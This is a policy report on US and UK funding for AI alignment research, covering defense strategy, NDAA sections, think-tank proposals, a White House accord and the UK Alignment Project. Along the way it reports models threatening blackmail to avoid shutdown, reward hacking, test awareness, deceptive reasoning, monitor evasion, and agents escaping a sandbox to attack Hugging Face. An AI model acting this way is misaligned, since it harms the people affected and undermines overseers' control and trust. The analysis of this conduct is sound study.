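Each project has a single leader, reports progress monthly, and had six months to give a first demonstration. The word "interpretable" appears once in the list, under Project Grant, where it describes the results of putting pressure on an adversary. Agent Network has the most obvious need for alignment research, since an agent with the wrong objective could affect a strike, but its description does not mention any.

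Hegseth planned to pay for the projects from existing budgets, a reserve fund, and the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 tax and spending law. The public text gives no amounts and assigns no money to alignment or interpretability, though the classified annexes, which cover further initiatives, could include some. The department's fiscal year 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. That sum covered drones, ground vehicles, ships and their software, with $200 million specifically for AI and automation.

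Hegseth gave more exact instructions on talent. Each part of the department had 60 days to submit a plan for hiring and developing AI staff, and the under secretary for personnel then had 30 days to approve, change or reject it. That order covers three of the five questions (who, what and when). The strategy has no alignment research request to score, which fits the hypothesis that such requests are rarer.

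Its silence did not stop the research, because DARPA, which is part of the same department, announced AI Forge five months later.

### The department's definition of alignment

The Chief Digital and AI Office publishes the glossary mentioned earlier, which defines alignment as a measure of whether models represent "human preferences or values". The entry applies only to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, so it would not cover CNAS's example of a misaligned targeting system. The definition's wording comes from a 2022 list of keywords for BIG-bench, a set of tests for language models.

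A companion entry defines the "alignment problem" as AI responses that fail to match people's "moral or aesthetic preferences". This definition would cover a model that wrote tasteless poetry but might not cover an agent that marked supplies as delivered before they arrived, though that agent clearly failed to pursue its operator's objective. The office files both entries under ethics and governance, and data poisoning and model theft under security. An officer who relied on the glossary could reasonably conclude that "imperfect alignment" is a problem of manners and values, which makes Hegseth's trade-off look much safer than it would under the technical definition.

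The glossary's entry for "governable", which comes from the department's 2022 strategy on responsible AI, is closer to the technical idea. A governable system fulfills its intended function, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and allows people to switch it off if it misbehaves. The glossary has no entry for interpretability.

In November 2026 the office became the Super Intelligence Office, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Its programs continue under the new name.

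### The dispute with Anthropic

Defining alignment by human preferences leaves open whose preferences count, and Hegseth answered that question for the department in his strategy. He told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. He also gave them 90 days to set benchmarks for a model's "objectivity", because he did not want ideological "tuning" to distort its answers.

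Within weeks, the Pentagon was in a confrontation with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. CNAS attributes the confrontation partly to different views of how to handle reliability and alignment in military AI. On February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement on the company's talks with the Pentagon. OpenAI published an account of its own agreement with the Pentagon two days later. CNBC reported in March that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had said Claude would "pollute" the defense supply chain.

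The technical definition of alignment does not resolve disagreements between a model's developer and its operator. If a model refuses an officer's lawful order because its developer trained it to, the officer would consider it misaligned, while the developer would consider it to be working correctly. A contract clause may not settle the matter either, because the model may keep refusing such orders until someone retrains it, even after the company deletes its usage policy.

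CNAS points out that military work often requires behavior that developers train models to avoid, such as withholding information, deceiving an enemy and using force. Developers have responded with written specifications that rank whose instructions a model should follow. Alignment research could help a model follow such a ranking reliably, including in situations its trainers did not foresee, but who should rank first is a matter for law and contracts. Publicly funded research may still favor the operator in practice, since AI Forge's stated aim is AI that carries out its operator's intent.

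### Four sections of the 2026 act

The annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets defense policy and authorizes programs but does not appropriate money, so no section of it can fund research by itself. Four sections of the 2026 act relate to alignment.

| Section | Task | Kind of work | Duty or option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1533 | Write a framework for assessing AI models and apply it to major systems | Testing | Duty |
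| 1535 | Prepare policy for AI more advanced than any that exists | Planning | Duty |
| 6603 | Set testing standards for public models used in classified settings | Testing | Duty |
| 224 | Establish national-security AI institutes | Research and training | Option |

#### Section 1533: assessing models

According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the Defense Department had until June 1, 2026 to form a team under its chief digital and AI officer. The team has until June 1, 2027 to finish a standard framework for assessing AI models, and the department must apply it to all major AI systems by January 1, 2028. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The section does not specify a funding amount.

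Nothing in the list requires a test for misalignment, though several items allow one. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* interprets the ethical principles as the department's own. If those principles still include "governable", the team could require evidence that a system avoids unintended consequences and that people can shut it down. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) discusses the section in connection with misalignment and warns that misalignment could lead to loss of control as the military comes to depend on AI. Apollo evaluates models for such risks, so it has an interest in a broad reading of the section.

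The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive section 1533 because it is a statute, but the section has two gaps. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, so the department would not have to assess an AI tool that 60 specialists use to plan strikes. The assessments may also lag behind the models. If officials follow the 30-day rule, a model they assess in 2027 may be out of use before the final deadline.

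#### Section 1535: planning for AGI

Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee covers AI more advanced than any existing system, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), it must forecast the technology's development, study what adversaries are doing, examine whether people could override such a system, and propose guardrails that keep appropriate human decision-making. The act does not define AGI. The department's glossary calls it "human-like intelligence that can be applied widely", a description some readers might apply to current models.

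The committee's report is due by January 31, 2027, and the department must publish the unclassified part. The report must estimate "broad resource requirements" for AI, including funding and staff, and set measurable goals to guide budgets. The committee could use it to propose a budget for alignment research, although Congress did not specifically ask for one. A proposal would probably come too late for the fiscal year 2028 budget request, which the president would normally send to Congress in early 2027. Section 1535 also scores three out of five, for naming the actor, the subject and the date.

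#### Section 6603: testing for the intelligence agencies

Section 6603 covers publicly available models that intelligence agencies run in classified settings. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, it requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set testing standards that account for risk and to ensure that agencies have secure places to evaluate models. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* compares the criteria with those in the previous section, which include safety, transparency, lawfulness and trustworthiness.

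These qualities are broad, and an agency could test for all of them without checking whether a model pursues its operator's objective. The secure test environments could be more valuable, because classified work may produce situations that public tests never include. According to AGORA's summary, the section also limits the agencies' authority over changes to models on grounds of viewpoint bias, so Congress has decided a small part of who shapes a model's values.

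#### Section 224: the option to fund research

Section 224 is the only one of the four that could lead directly to research grants, but it leaves the department to decide whether to create the institutes. *H.R. 5466* (2025), a House bill for the same purpose, provides that the secretary "may establish at least one" institute at an eligible host institution. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 224* (2025) lists interdisciplinary research, partnerships and workforce development among the institutes' purposes, and AAU's *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note* describes their subject as cross-cutting AI challenges. Interpretability research would qualify, but so would unrelated work, such as improving software for scheduling aircraft repairs.

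The Senate sponsor, John Cornyn, seems to have had other priorities. In his office's *Pres. Trump Signs Cornyn Bill to Advance Defense Innovation & Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he listed the measure's aims as innovation, workforce development and readiness for AI, and praised the senior military colleges. He also said it would write part of the Action Plan into law. His description fits the plan's workforce proposals better than its interpretability program.

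### Why testing does not replace research

Congress required testing and planning but left research optional. Reliable tests for misalignment do not yet exist. If the department had them, these priorities would make sense, because refusing to buy models that fail would give every supplier a reason to improve them.

CNAS cites Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, as an example. On some misalignment tests, the model indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be taking a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more often. An evaluator who only read the model's answers would have judged it safer than it was, and correcting that judgment required interpretability research. If the team under section 1533 finishes its framework before interpretability methods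 are dependable, it could certify models that merely behave well during tests.

The steering committee can recommend that people keep the ability to override an advanced system, but engineers would still have to find a way to build that ability. The sections do create a need for research, and officials who must certify a model by a fixed date may ask for money to learn how.

The same act leads more directly to action on protecting AI from theft. Section 6601 tells the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare. Section 1513 orders security standards that will become requirements in the relevant procurement contracts. Neither section funds research, but security specialists already have methods, such as access controls and background checks, that can be written into a contract.

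### The 2027 act and its money

By late November 2026, Congress had not finished the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on a joint text. Early drafts still emphasized testing and deployment. A House Armed Services Committee subcommittee draft had sections titled "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework" and "Department of Defense AI Incident and Vulnerability Reporting Program". A reporting program could help alignment researchers by giving them real failures to study, if the department shared them.

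The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as reported in May, includes a review of how intelligence agencies use AI to support targeting and a section on improving their AI standards. It would also give the AI Security Center more functions.

Spending was also unsettled. The administration had asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure within a separate $350 billion package that Congress could pass without the usual Senate supermajority, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. A thousandth of the $46 billion would exceed the $30 million a year estimated earlier for AI Forge.

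The Senate's bill would provide about $1.07 trillion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. That total shows little about funding for alignment research. Since DARPA can pay for AI Forge from its general appropriation, Congress could fund or cut the program without voting on interpretability.

In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine predicted that Congress would settle the authorization act and defense spending at the same time. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, however, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), a law firm's analysis, described a growing risk of a year-long continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps spending near the previous year's level. The Pentagon first operated under one for a full year in fiscal year 2025.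 Such laws usually bar new programs, so an institute under section 224 would probably have to wait unless the department had already started it.

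## Proposals of 2026, before and after the agent incidents

On March 24, 2026, about ten weeks after Hegseth accepted the risks of imperfect alignment, CNAS published *Off Target*. The paper is entirely about alignment, which the strategies described so far give a paragraph or a heading at most. Its three authors wrote it for the military and intelligence officials who were buying the models.

### Trust as the limit on military use

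CNAS starts from the fact that agencies limit what a model can see and do when they don't fully trust it. An analysis system works with restricted data, a planning system cannot carry out its own plans, and a cyber system runs under human supervision in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Agencies lose little from these limits while the models are mediocre, because a model that misreads every third report would not become much more useful if it could read every agency's files.

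Keeping the same limits means giving up more as models improve. A system that can speed up a campaign needs a connection to the command network, and one that is good at cyber operations works best on the open internet. According to the paper, once models are this capable, the main limit on their military use will be officials' doubt that they will pursue the officials' objectives, rather than what the models can do. The advantage will then go to the country that can rely on its systems.

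This assumes that officials will hold back models they distrust. Hegseth's strategy gives staff 30 days to put a new model into use, which suggests otherwise. If commanders deploy models they distrust anyway, misalignment won't slow adoption but will cause accidents later. The case for research would be as strong as before, but it would rest on safety, and it would be harder to argue that alignment determines who wins the race.

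The paper also explains why misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability. Greater capability can make a misaligned system worse, and tests can miss the fault, as the earlier examples of the targeting system and the coin agent showed. CNAS adds that a misaligned system's errors are more likely to compound. Suppose two supply models have the same error rate on single deliveries. One makes random mistakes in forecasting fuel, so some bases get too much and others too little, and the next week's deliveries correct part of the error. The other has learned to keep depots full, although its operators want units supplied, so it holds fuel back every week and may work around a clerk who tries to release it.

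It is uncertain how often real models behave like this. In June 2025 Anthropic placed leading models in simulated companies where they could read and send email. In one scenario a model could avoid being shut down by threatening to expose an executive's affair, and leading models regularly made that threat. Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and Anthropic's researchers accepted that real work would rarely combine so many incentives to misbehave. CNAS reports both points and agrees that misbehavior in actual use had so far been milder. But it cites OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 on conversations typical of real use, in which the model sometimes gave users information that contradicted its written reasoning, including invented citations.

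Part of the cause is that, since late 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks such as fixing a program. This training also reinforces any trick that earns the reward. In an older experiment, a robot arm trained on human feedback to grasp objects learned to put itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the people scoring it. According to the paper, later models from OpenAI and Anthropic showed less of this behavior even as they became more capable, so developers can reduce the problem, though progress has been uneven.

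Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and supervisors can sometimes catch an intention to deceive there. A government procurement office might therefore decide to reject any model whose reasoning contains such a passage. The developer could satisfy that rule by training the model to stop writing the passage, which would remove the evidence but leave the behavior in place. Even a reasonable purchasing rule can have this kind of harmful effect if officials write it before they understand the research.

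### One recommendation in eight

The paper makes eight recommendations to the government:

- build expertise in alignment, and add the subject to CAISI's work;
- create test environments that closely resemble real national-security systems;
- run exercises that assume a model is working against its operators;
- fund foundational research on alignment;
- develop ways to verify how a company trained a model without exposing its trade secrets;
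- buy from several competing developers;
- use purchasing to support independent evaluators;
- prepare to bring technical experts into government quickly.

CNAS's research recommendation is three sentences long and addressed to NSF, DARPA and IARPA. It gives no sum, date or list of topics, though topics do appear elsewhere in the paper. CNAS notes, for example, that there has been little research on whether military settings make models more prone to misbehave, and its proposals on test environments and verifying training would both need research money. Counting only the recommendation with "research" in its title therefore understates how much of the advice depends on research.

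The advice on experts is more practical and detailed. Agencies should grant security clearances in advance, shorten the clearance process, keep the experts on standby through existing contracts with AI developers, and widen hiring powers so that people can move between companies and government. An official could begin drafting a contract amendment from that list. The research paragraph contains nothing as ready to use, although Kraprayoon had shown a year earlier that a memo writer could design a fellowship and estimate its cost.

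However, the research request scores higher on the five questions. It names three agencies, while the advice on experts is for "the national security enterprise", which covers dozens of offices. The two requests differ in means, which none of the five questions covers.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, paid for the paper. It also shared the cost of NSF's safety program in 2023. CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control over its work. Coefficient Giving funds alignment research and presumably wants the government to fund more of it, which may help explain why a security think tank devoted a paper to the subject. That interest does not explain why the paper's research request is short, since the funder would have had reason to want a longer one.

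### Two proposals from May

In spring 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model called Mythos Preview had cyber capabilities the company judged too dangerous to release publicly, and the White House began to consider executive action. In mid-May, two think tanks published advice within a day of each other, both mainly concerned with hackers, spies and weapons.

The America First Policy Institute, founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, called for a national-security strategy for AI. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahmood (2026) divides the strategy into four pillars: understanding AI within government, leading in innovation and adoption, denying advanced AI to adversaries, and preparing for new threats. He rejects the "safetyism" and "doomerism" of earlier policy, but warns that the potential for "large-scale malfunction"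 grows in hard-to-predict ways as more capable AI agents take on higher-stakes work.

None of the four pillars includes research into such malfunctions. The closest items are independent testing of frontier models and "sufficient AI talent and expertise" in the government. The rest of the strategy is just as general. For example, Mahmood wants to secure "the entire AI supply chain" from theft but doesn't give a sum, a date or a responsible agency. He was outlining a strategy for others to write, so the lack of any mention of research money is weak evidence of his priorities. The omission of the research itself is stronger evidence, because the outline includes robots, drones and permits for data centers.

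*After Mythos*, by Rosen and Covino of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gave research more space. Under one of its ten headings, the White House would obtain voluntary commitments from AI companies to set aside part of their computing power for automating safety and security research, including work on robustness, control and interpretability. The Energy Department would also buy computing power and negotiate access to frontier models so that the government could run its own safety research in secure facilities. Gladstone AI had proposed something similar two years earlier.

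"Automating" here means having AI systems do the research. That could produce far more research than grants to universities, which have to find and train people first. But CNAS warns that a misaligned model working on AI development could overlook alignment problems in its successors or generate training data that reinforces its own tendencies. People would have to check the automated researchers' work, and to do that well they would need reliable alignment methods, which the research is meant to develop.

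Rosen and Covino also wanted more money for the science of testing, through CAISI, the Energy Department's laboratories and DARPA. They asked DARPA to expand AI Forge more than two weeks before the agency formally announced the program. They wanted research on models that recognize when they are being tested, the difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do, and whether safeguards work. All three topics would help reveal whether a system pursues its intended objectives, so this report counts them as alignment research. The only dollar figure in the memo is at least $84 million a year for CAISI, mostly for testing and standards.

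The table scores the spring proposals.

| Request | Who acts? | On what? | How much money? | By when? | How is success judged? | Answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS: alignment research | NSF, DARPA and IARPA | Alignment research that companies neglect | No sum | No date | No measure | 2 of 5 |
| CNAS: experts on standby | Partly: the national-security enterprise | Precleared experts under existing contracts | No sum | No date | No measure | 1 of 5 |
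| Mahmood: AI talent | Partly: the US government | Partly: "sufficient" talent | No sum | No date | No measure | 0 of 5 |
| Rosen and Covino: automated safety research | The White House and AI companies | Safety and security research done by AI | Partly: a portion of companies' computing power | No date | No measure | 2 of 5 |
| Rosen and Covino: research on testing | CAISI, DARPA and Energy laboratories | Three problems in testing models | No sum | No date | No measure | 2 of 5 |
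| Rosen and Covino: CAISI's budget | The White House and Congress | CAISI's duties under the Action Plan | At least $84 million a year | Partly: annual, with no first year | No measure | 3 of 5 |
| Rosen and Covino: secure data center pilot | The White House, Pentagon, intelligence agencies and CAISI | A small facility to test strong security | No sum | No date | Partly: findings on feasibility and cost | 2 of 5 |
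| Rosen and Covino: reserve corps | No one named | Cleared experts for AI emergencies | No sum | No date | No measure | 1 of 5 |

In these papers, the research requests are at least as precise as those on talent and as precise as the one on protecting model weights. Only the budget for a testing agency is more precise.

The June memorandum, NSPM-11, came between these proposals and the summer's incidents, and two of its provisions affect the proposals. Under Biden, a civilian standards body tested frontier models on a voluntary basis. The new approach "brings testing in-house", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. That complicates the plan to build up CAISI, which is part of that civilian body. The memorandum also requires contracts to ensure that no company can "materially modify" a system without the government's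 knowledge and approval, according to an analysis from Fudan University. The clause would stop a company from changing a model mid-operation, but it could also delay a repair if a company discovered a hidden objective and had to wait for permission to retrain the model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

According to the Institute for Progress, copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal sandbox in July 2026, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the copies isolated, but they found ways to exchange messages and shared flaws they had found in common software libraries. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,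 reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) concluded that the main aim seemed to be to learn how their test was scored. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less complex incidents.

The attack resembles the behavior that CNAS had described in March, in which models trained for rewards look for shortcuts to them. It was also a security failure, because a stronger sandbox would have held the agents whatever their objective. Officials could respond by building stronger sandboxes, or by paying researchers to find out why training had produced agents that attacked them. Stronger sandboxes are easier to specify and quicker to buy than that research.

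### Twenty-three recommendations in August

On August 6 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published the fullest set of proposals to follow the attack, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The paper responds mainly to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. It interprets pacing as a conditional rule. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous, and a company that crossed that threshold would have reasons to move people and computing power into selling existing AI more widely or making further automation safer.

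None of the report's 23 recommendations is specifically about funding alignment research, but two include it as a detail. In one, Congress would give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and CAISI could sign contracts with AI companies to support priority work, such as "compute subsidies for alignment teams". The subsidies could reach alignment researchers inside companies, who already have access to the models' weights, but the report doesn't say how much of the $84 million would go to them.

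Under the other proposal, CAISI would write guidelines that cover, among other things, how companies should divide resources between making models more capable and improving monitoring, control and alignment. This could matter more than any grant program. According to the Institute for Progress, leading companies now use more computing power to develop new models than to serve customers, so redirecting even a small share of it could be worth more than DARPA spends on AI Forge. But the guidelines would be advisory, the threshold might never be crossed, and the report doesn't propose a share. Hendrycks and his co-authors also left the share unspecified in 2025.

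The report also has evidence on whether computing power can produce alignment research. In an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, models working for five to seven days achieved a 97 percent improvement in performance, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. If that result holds more widely, a government would get more from subsidizing computing power than from paying salaries. But the experiment had a score that the models could raise, and nobody has a comparable score for whether a model conceals an objective. The Institute for Progress itself warns that gains on problems with checkable answers may not carry over to messier ones.

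The report cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example of losing control of AI and uses it to support two kinds of recommendation. One is disclosure, because neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to reveal the incident. The other is a secure computing cluster where the government and its partners could test dangerous models with less risk of escape. The report does not use the attack to argue for research into why the agents behaved as they did.

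Six of the paper's recommendations concern verification technology, which would let rival companies or countries check how each other's AI chips are being used. DARPA would build prototypes, as its predecessor did for monitoring nuclear tests in the 1960s, and NSF would fund the underlying science. A new consortium would lend hardware to research teams and run prize competitions, including one in which teams sign mock agreements and win money for cheating without being caught. The plan is detailed even though the field is young, has no proven methods and, by some optimistic measures, has barely 50 people working in it worldwide.

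This kind of verification isn't alignment research, because it would show what a data center was computing but reveal little about the resulting model's objectives.

| Request by Fist and colleagues | Who acts? | On what? | How much money? | By when? | How is success judged? | Answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for alignment teams | CAISI | Computing power for alignment research at AI companies | Partly: an unspecified part of $84 million a year | No date | No measure | 2 of 5 |
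| Verification research | DARPA and NSF | Ways to check how AI chips are used | No sum | No date | Partly: working prototypes | 2 of 5 |
| Secure cluster for model weights | The Pentagon, intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centers | A facility that can resist theft by states | $37–50 million for a pilot | No date | Meeting level 4 or 5 of RAND's security scale | 4 of 5 |

The cost of the secure cluster comes from RAND, which also estimated $277 million to $345 million for a full-size version. The pilot's cost alone would fund 25 to 33 AI Forge projects at the first-round limit. This is a clear case of the gap between alignment research and weight security that this report's hypothesis predicts. Reluctance to name sums cannot explain the gap, since the proposal also requests $80 million a year for a system to detect new pathogens.

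Their criteria for choosing policies don't explain the omission either. They favored measures that would be worth having even if automated research proved harmless, and alignment research easily meets that standard because customers want systems that do what they ask. They may believe that companies will do the research themselves once there is an incentive, which is also how their version of pacing would work.

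### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the short text. Each company promises internal controls, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all three.

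The accord's first promise is to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of models during training and deployment. The Action Plan had never used "alignment" in its technical sense. The accord, which the president signed, doesn't define the word, but the surrounding text refers to technology that "behaves as intended", which is close to the technical meaning. The promise also covers keeping models from breaking into computer systems when nobody intended them to, as OpenAI's agents had done in July.

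Monitoring alignment requires a method of measuring it. The auditors assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". They could confirm that a company's monitoring software ran every day and reported every alarm to the board, but the company would still pass the audit if its model had learned to behave well whenever it detected the monitor. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but the accord contains no program or money for developing better ways to measure alignment.

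The accord also leaves each company to choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, so two companies could pass audits that measured different things. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord's text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

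The accord identifies who acts and what they will monitor, which covers two of the five questions. Its use of outside auditors partly covers the question about success. It sets no deadline, although on the same day Trump gave federal officials 60 days to propose a definition of "Super Intelligence".

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. That list doesn't include universities, which would carry out most publicly funded alignment research. Clayton's tasks include developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" (quoted in Mint's *How to ensure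 that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*).

Clayton described his priorities in a television interview on October 17. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that a central one is a process for companies to report incidents, which the force may recommend making mandatory. He cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted on the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He said that companies are responsible for what their products do, and that he had told Anthropic to help the affected organizations repair their systems and to prevent a repeat.

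Making companies pay for their agents' break-ins could increase private spending on alignment by giving them a reason to study the causes. Mandatory reports would also give researchers real failures to examine, if the government shared the reports. Neither measure would fund research that companies have little reason to do.

Two later announcements also had purposes other than funding research. On November 5 the Justice Department made public its own task force. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists its six functions, which cover prosecutions, civil cases, and coordination with Clayton's force and other departments. Prosecutors don't normally fund science, so the task force is unlikely to have a research budget. Later that month Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission would make "super intelligence" a mandatory term, according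 to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

Clayton's force also scores two on the five questions, for having a named leader and a deadline. Its subject, oversight of AI, is too broad to count in full, and it has not announced a research budget or a measure of success. Its recommendations are due on February 1, 2027, 120 days after its creation. The Pentagon's committee on AGI must report one day earlier, with an estimate of the funding that advanced AI will require.

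## The United Kingdom's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, runs a grant program called the Alignment Project with a group of other funders. The program had already awarded grants to more than 60 projects when six American companies promised in September 2026 to monitor the alignment of their models. The institute defines alignment as developing systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours", which is close to the technical meaning.

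### From safety to security

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on serious risks, such as AI that helps people build chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, commit fraud or produce child sexual abuse material. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave the same explanation in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee.

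Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", though all his examples involve people misusing AI, and readers of the announcement could reasonably have expected alignment research to suffer. On May 6 the institute published a research agenda with three priorities. techUK (2025), the British technology industry's trade association, lists them as the most pressing risks, better testing methods, and "AI alignment and control".

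Britain dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Security Institute, as the United States did with its own institute later that year, but kept "alignment" as the name of a research program. The institute made alignment fit its new name by describing the harm in security terms. Its *Our priority research areas* includes two questions about AI actions that threaten "our collective security": how to prevent systems from taking such actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute calls the first question control and the second alignment.

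The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team also argued for spreading the work among many groups. It said that researchers who cannot tell which problems matter most tend to choose ones that are attractive in theory or easy to test, and so neglect others. The team proposed drafting "safety case sketches", which connect the claim that an AI system is safe to the arguments and evidence the claim needs. If a sketch depended on one AI catching another's lies, for example, mathematicians could work out when that is possible while another group tested it on real models.

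### Sixty grants

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology launched the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025, with more than £15 million (about $20 million). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier. The project's partners included Canada's AI safety institute, two British public research funders, the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

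The same announcement gives two reasons for the spending. The first, also given in the Action Plan, is that solving alignment would remove the lack of trust that hinders AI adoption. The second, which is not in the Action Plan, is a warning from Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, that misaligned and highly capable systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control".

Universities, nonprofits and companies from any country could apply for grants that typically ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a short first application, which reviewers judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to improve the proposal with a "Research Sponsor" assigned by the institute. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed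 the final proposals. The sponsor could help an economist who had never worked on AI, for example, apply a familiar method to an alignment problem.

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, about one in 13 of the applications. Before the awards, Irving wrote on social media that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. OpenAI, Microsoft and other new partners then joined, and in February 2026 the institute announced another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million.

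The shortfall suggests that, at least at this scale, a lack of money limited alignment research more than a lack of good proposals did. Irving was seeking donors when he wrote, so he had some reason to describe the applications generously. Still, the institute had already rejected about seven in eight of them.

The institute describes three of the projects in detail:

- LawZero, a nonprofit, is building "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
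- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. One of their subjects is what an AI system should remember, since its designers can make it forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution. Developers might then be able to predict which kind of model a training run will produce, and steer it away from a misaligned one.

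None of these projects resembles AI Forge's challenges, most of which start from a military or intelligence agency's need to rely on an AI system. The Stanford project studies training in general, and its researchers must still show that greater predictability gives developers more control. LawZero's readable messages, like models' written reasoning, may not match what the system is computing.

Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, sits on the project's advisory board. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but the application guidance has no rule on proposals from advisers' own organizations.

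The institute has reported no research findings from the grants. In August 2026 its website gave the number and size of the awards, and the projects were probably less than a year old. Grantees may have published papers on their own.

### The two programs compared

The table applies the five questions to the British fund's first round and repeats AI Forge's scores.

| Question | Alignment Project, first round | AI Forge by November 2026 |
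|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The AI Security Institute, with named partners | DARPA, with CAISI, NSF, Riverside Research and a Governing Council |
| On what? | Two questions, on control and alignment, with priority areas for each discipline | Fifteen specific challenges, then a revised list of nine |
| How much money? | Over £15 million at launch, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million | Partly: a limit for each project but no total |
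| By when? | Dates for each step, with decisions due by November 19, 2025 | Twelve months per project, with new rounds about every six months |
| How is success judged? | Partly: a final report, checked against outcomes agreed for each project | Partly: teams demonstrate results, with no stated threshold |
| Answered in full | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

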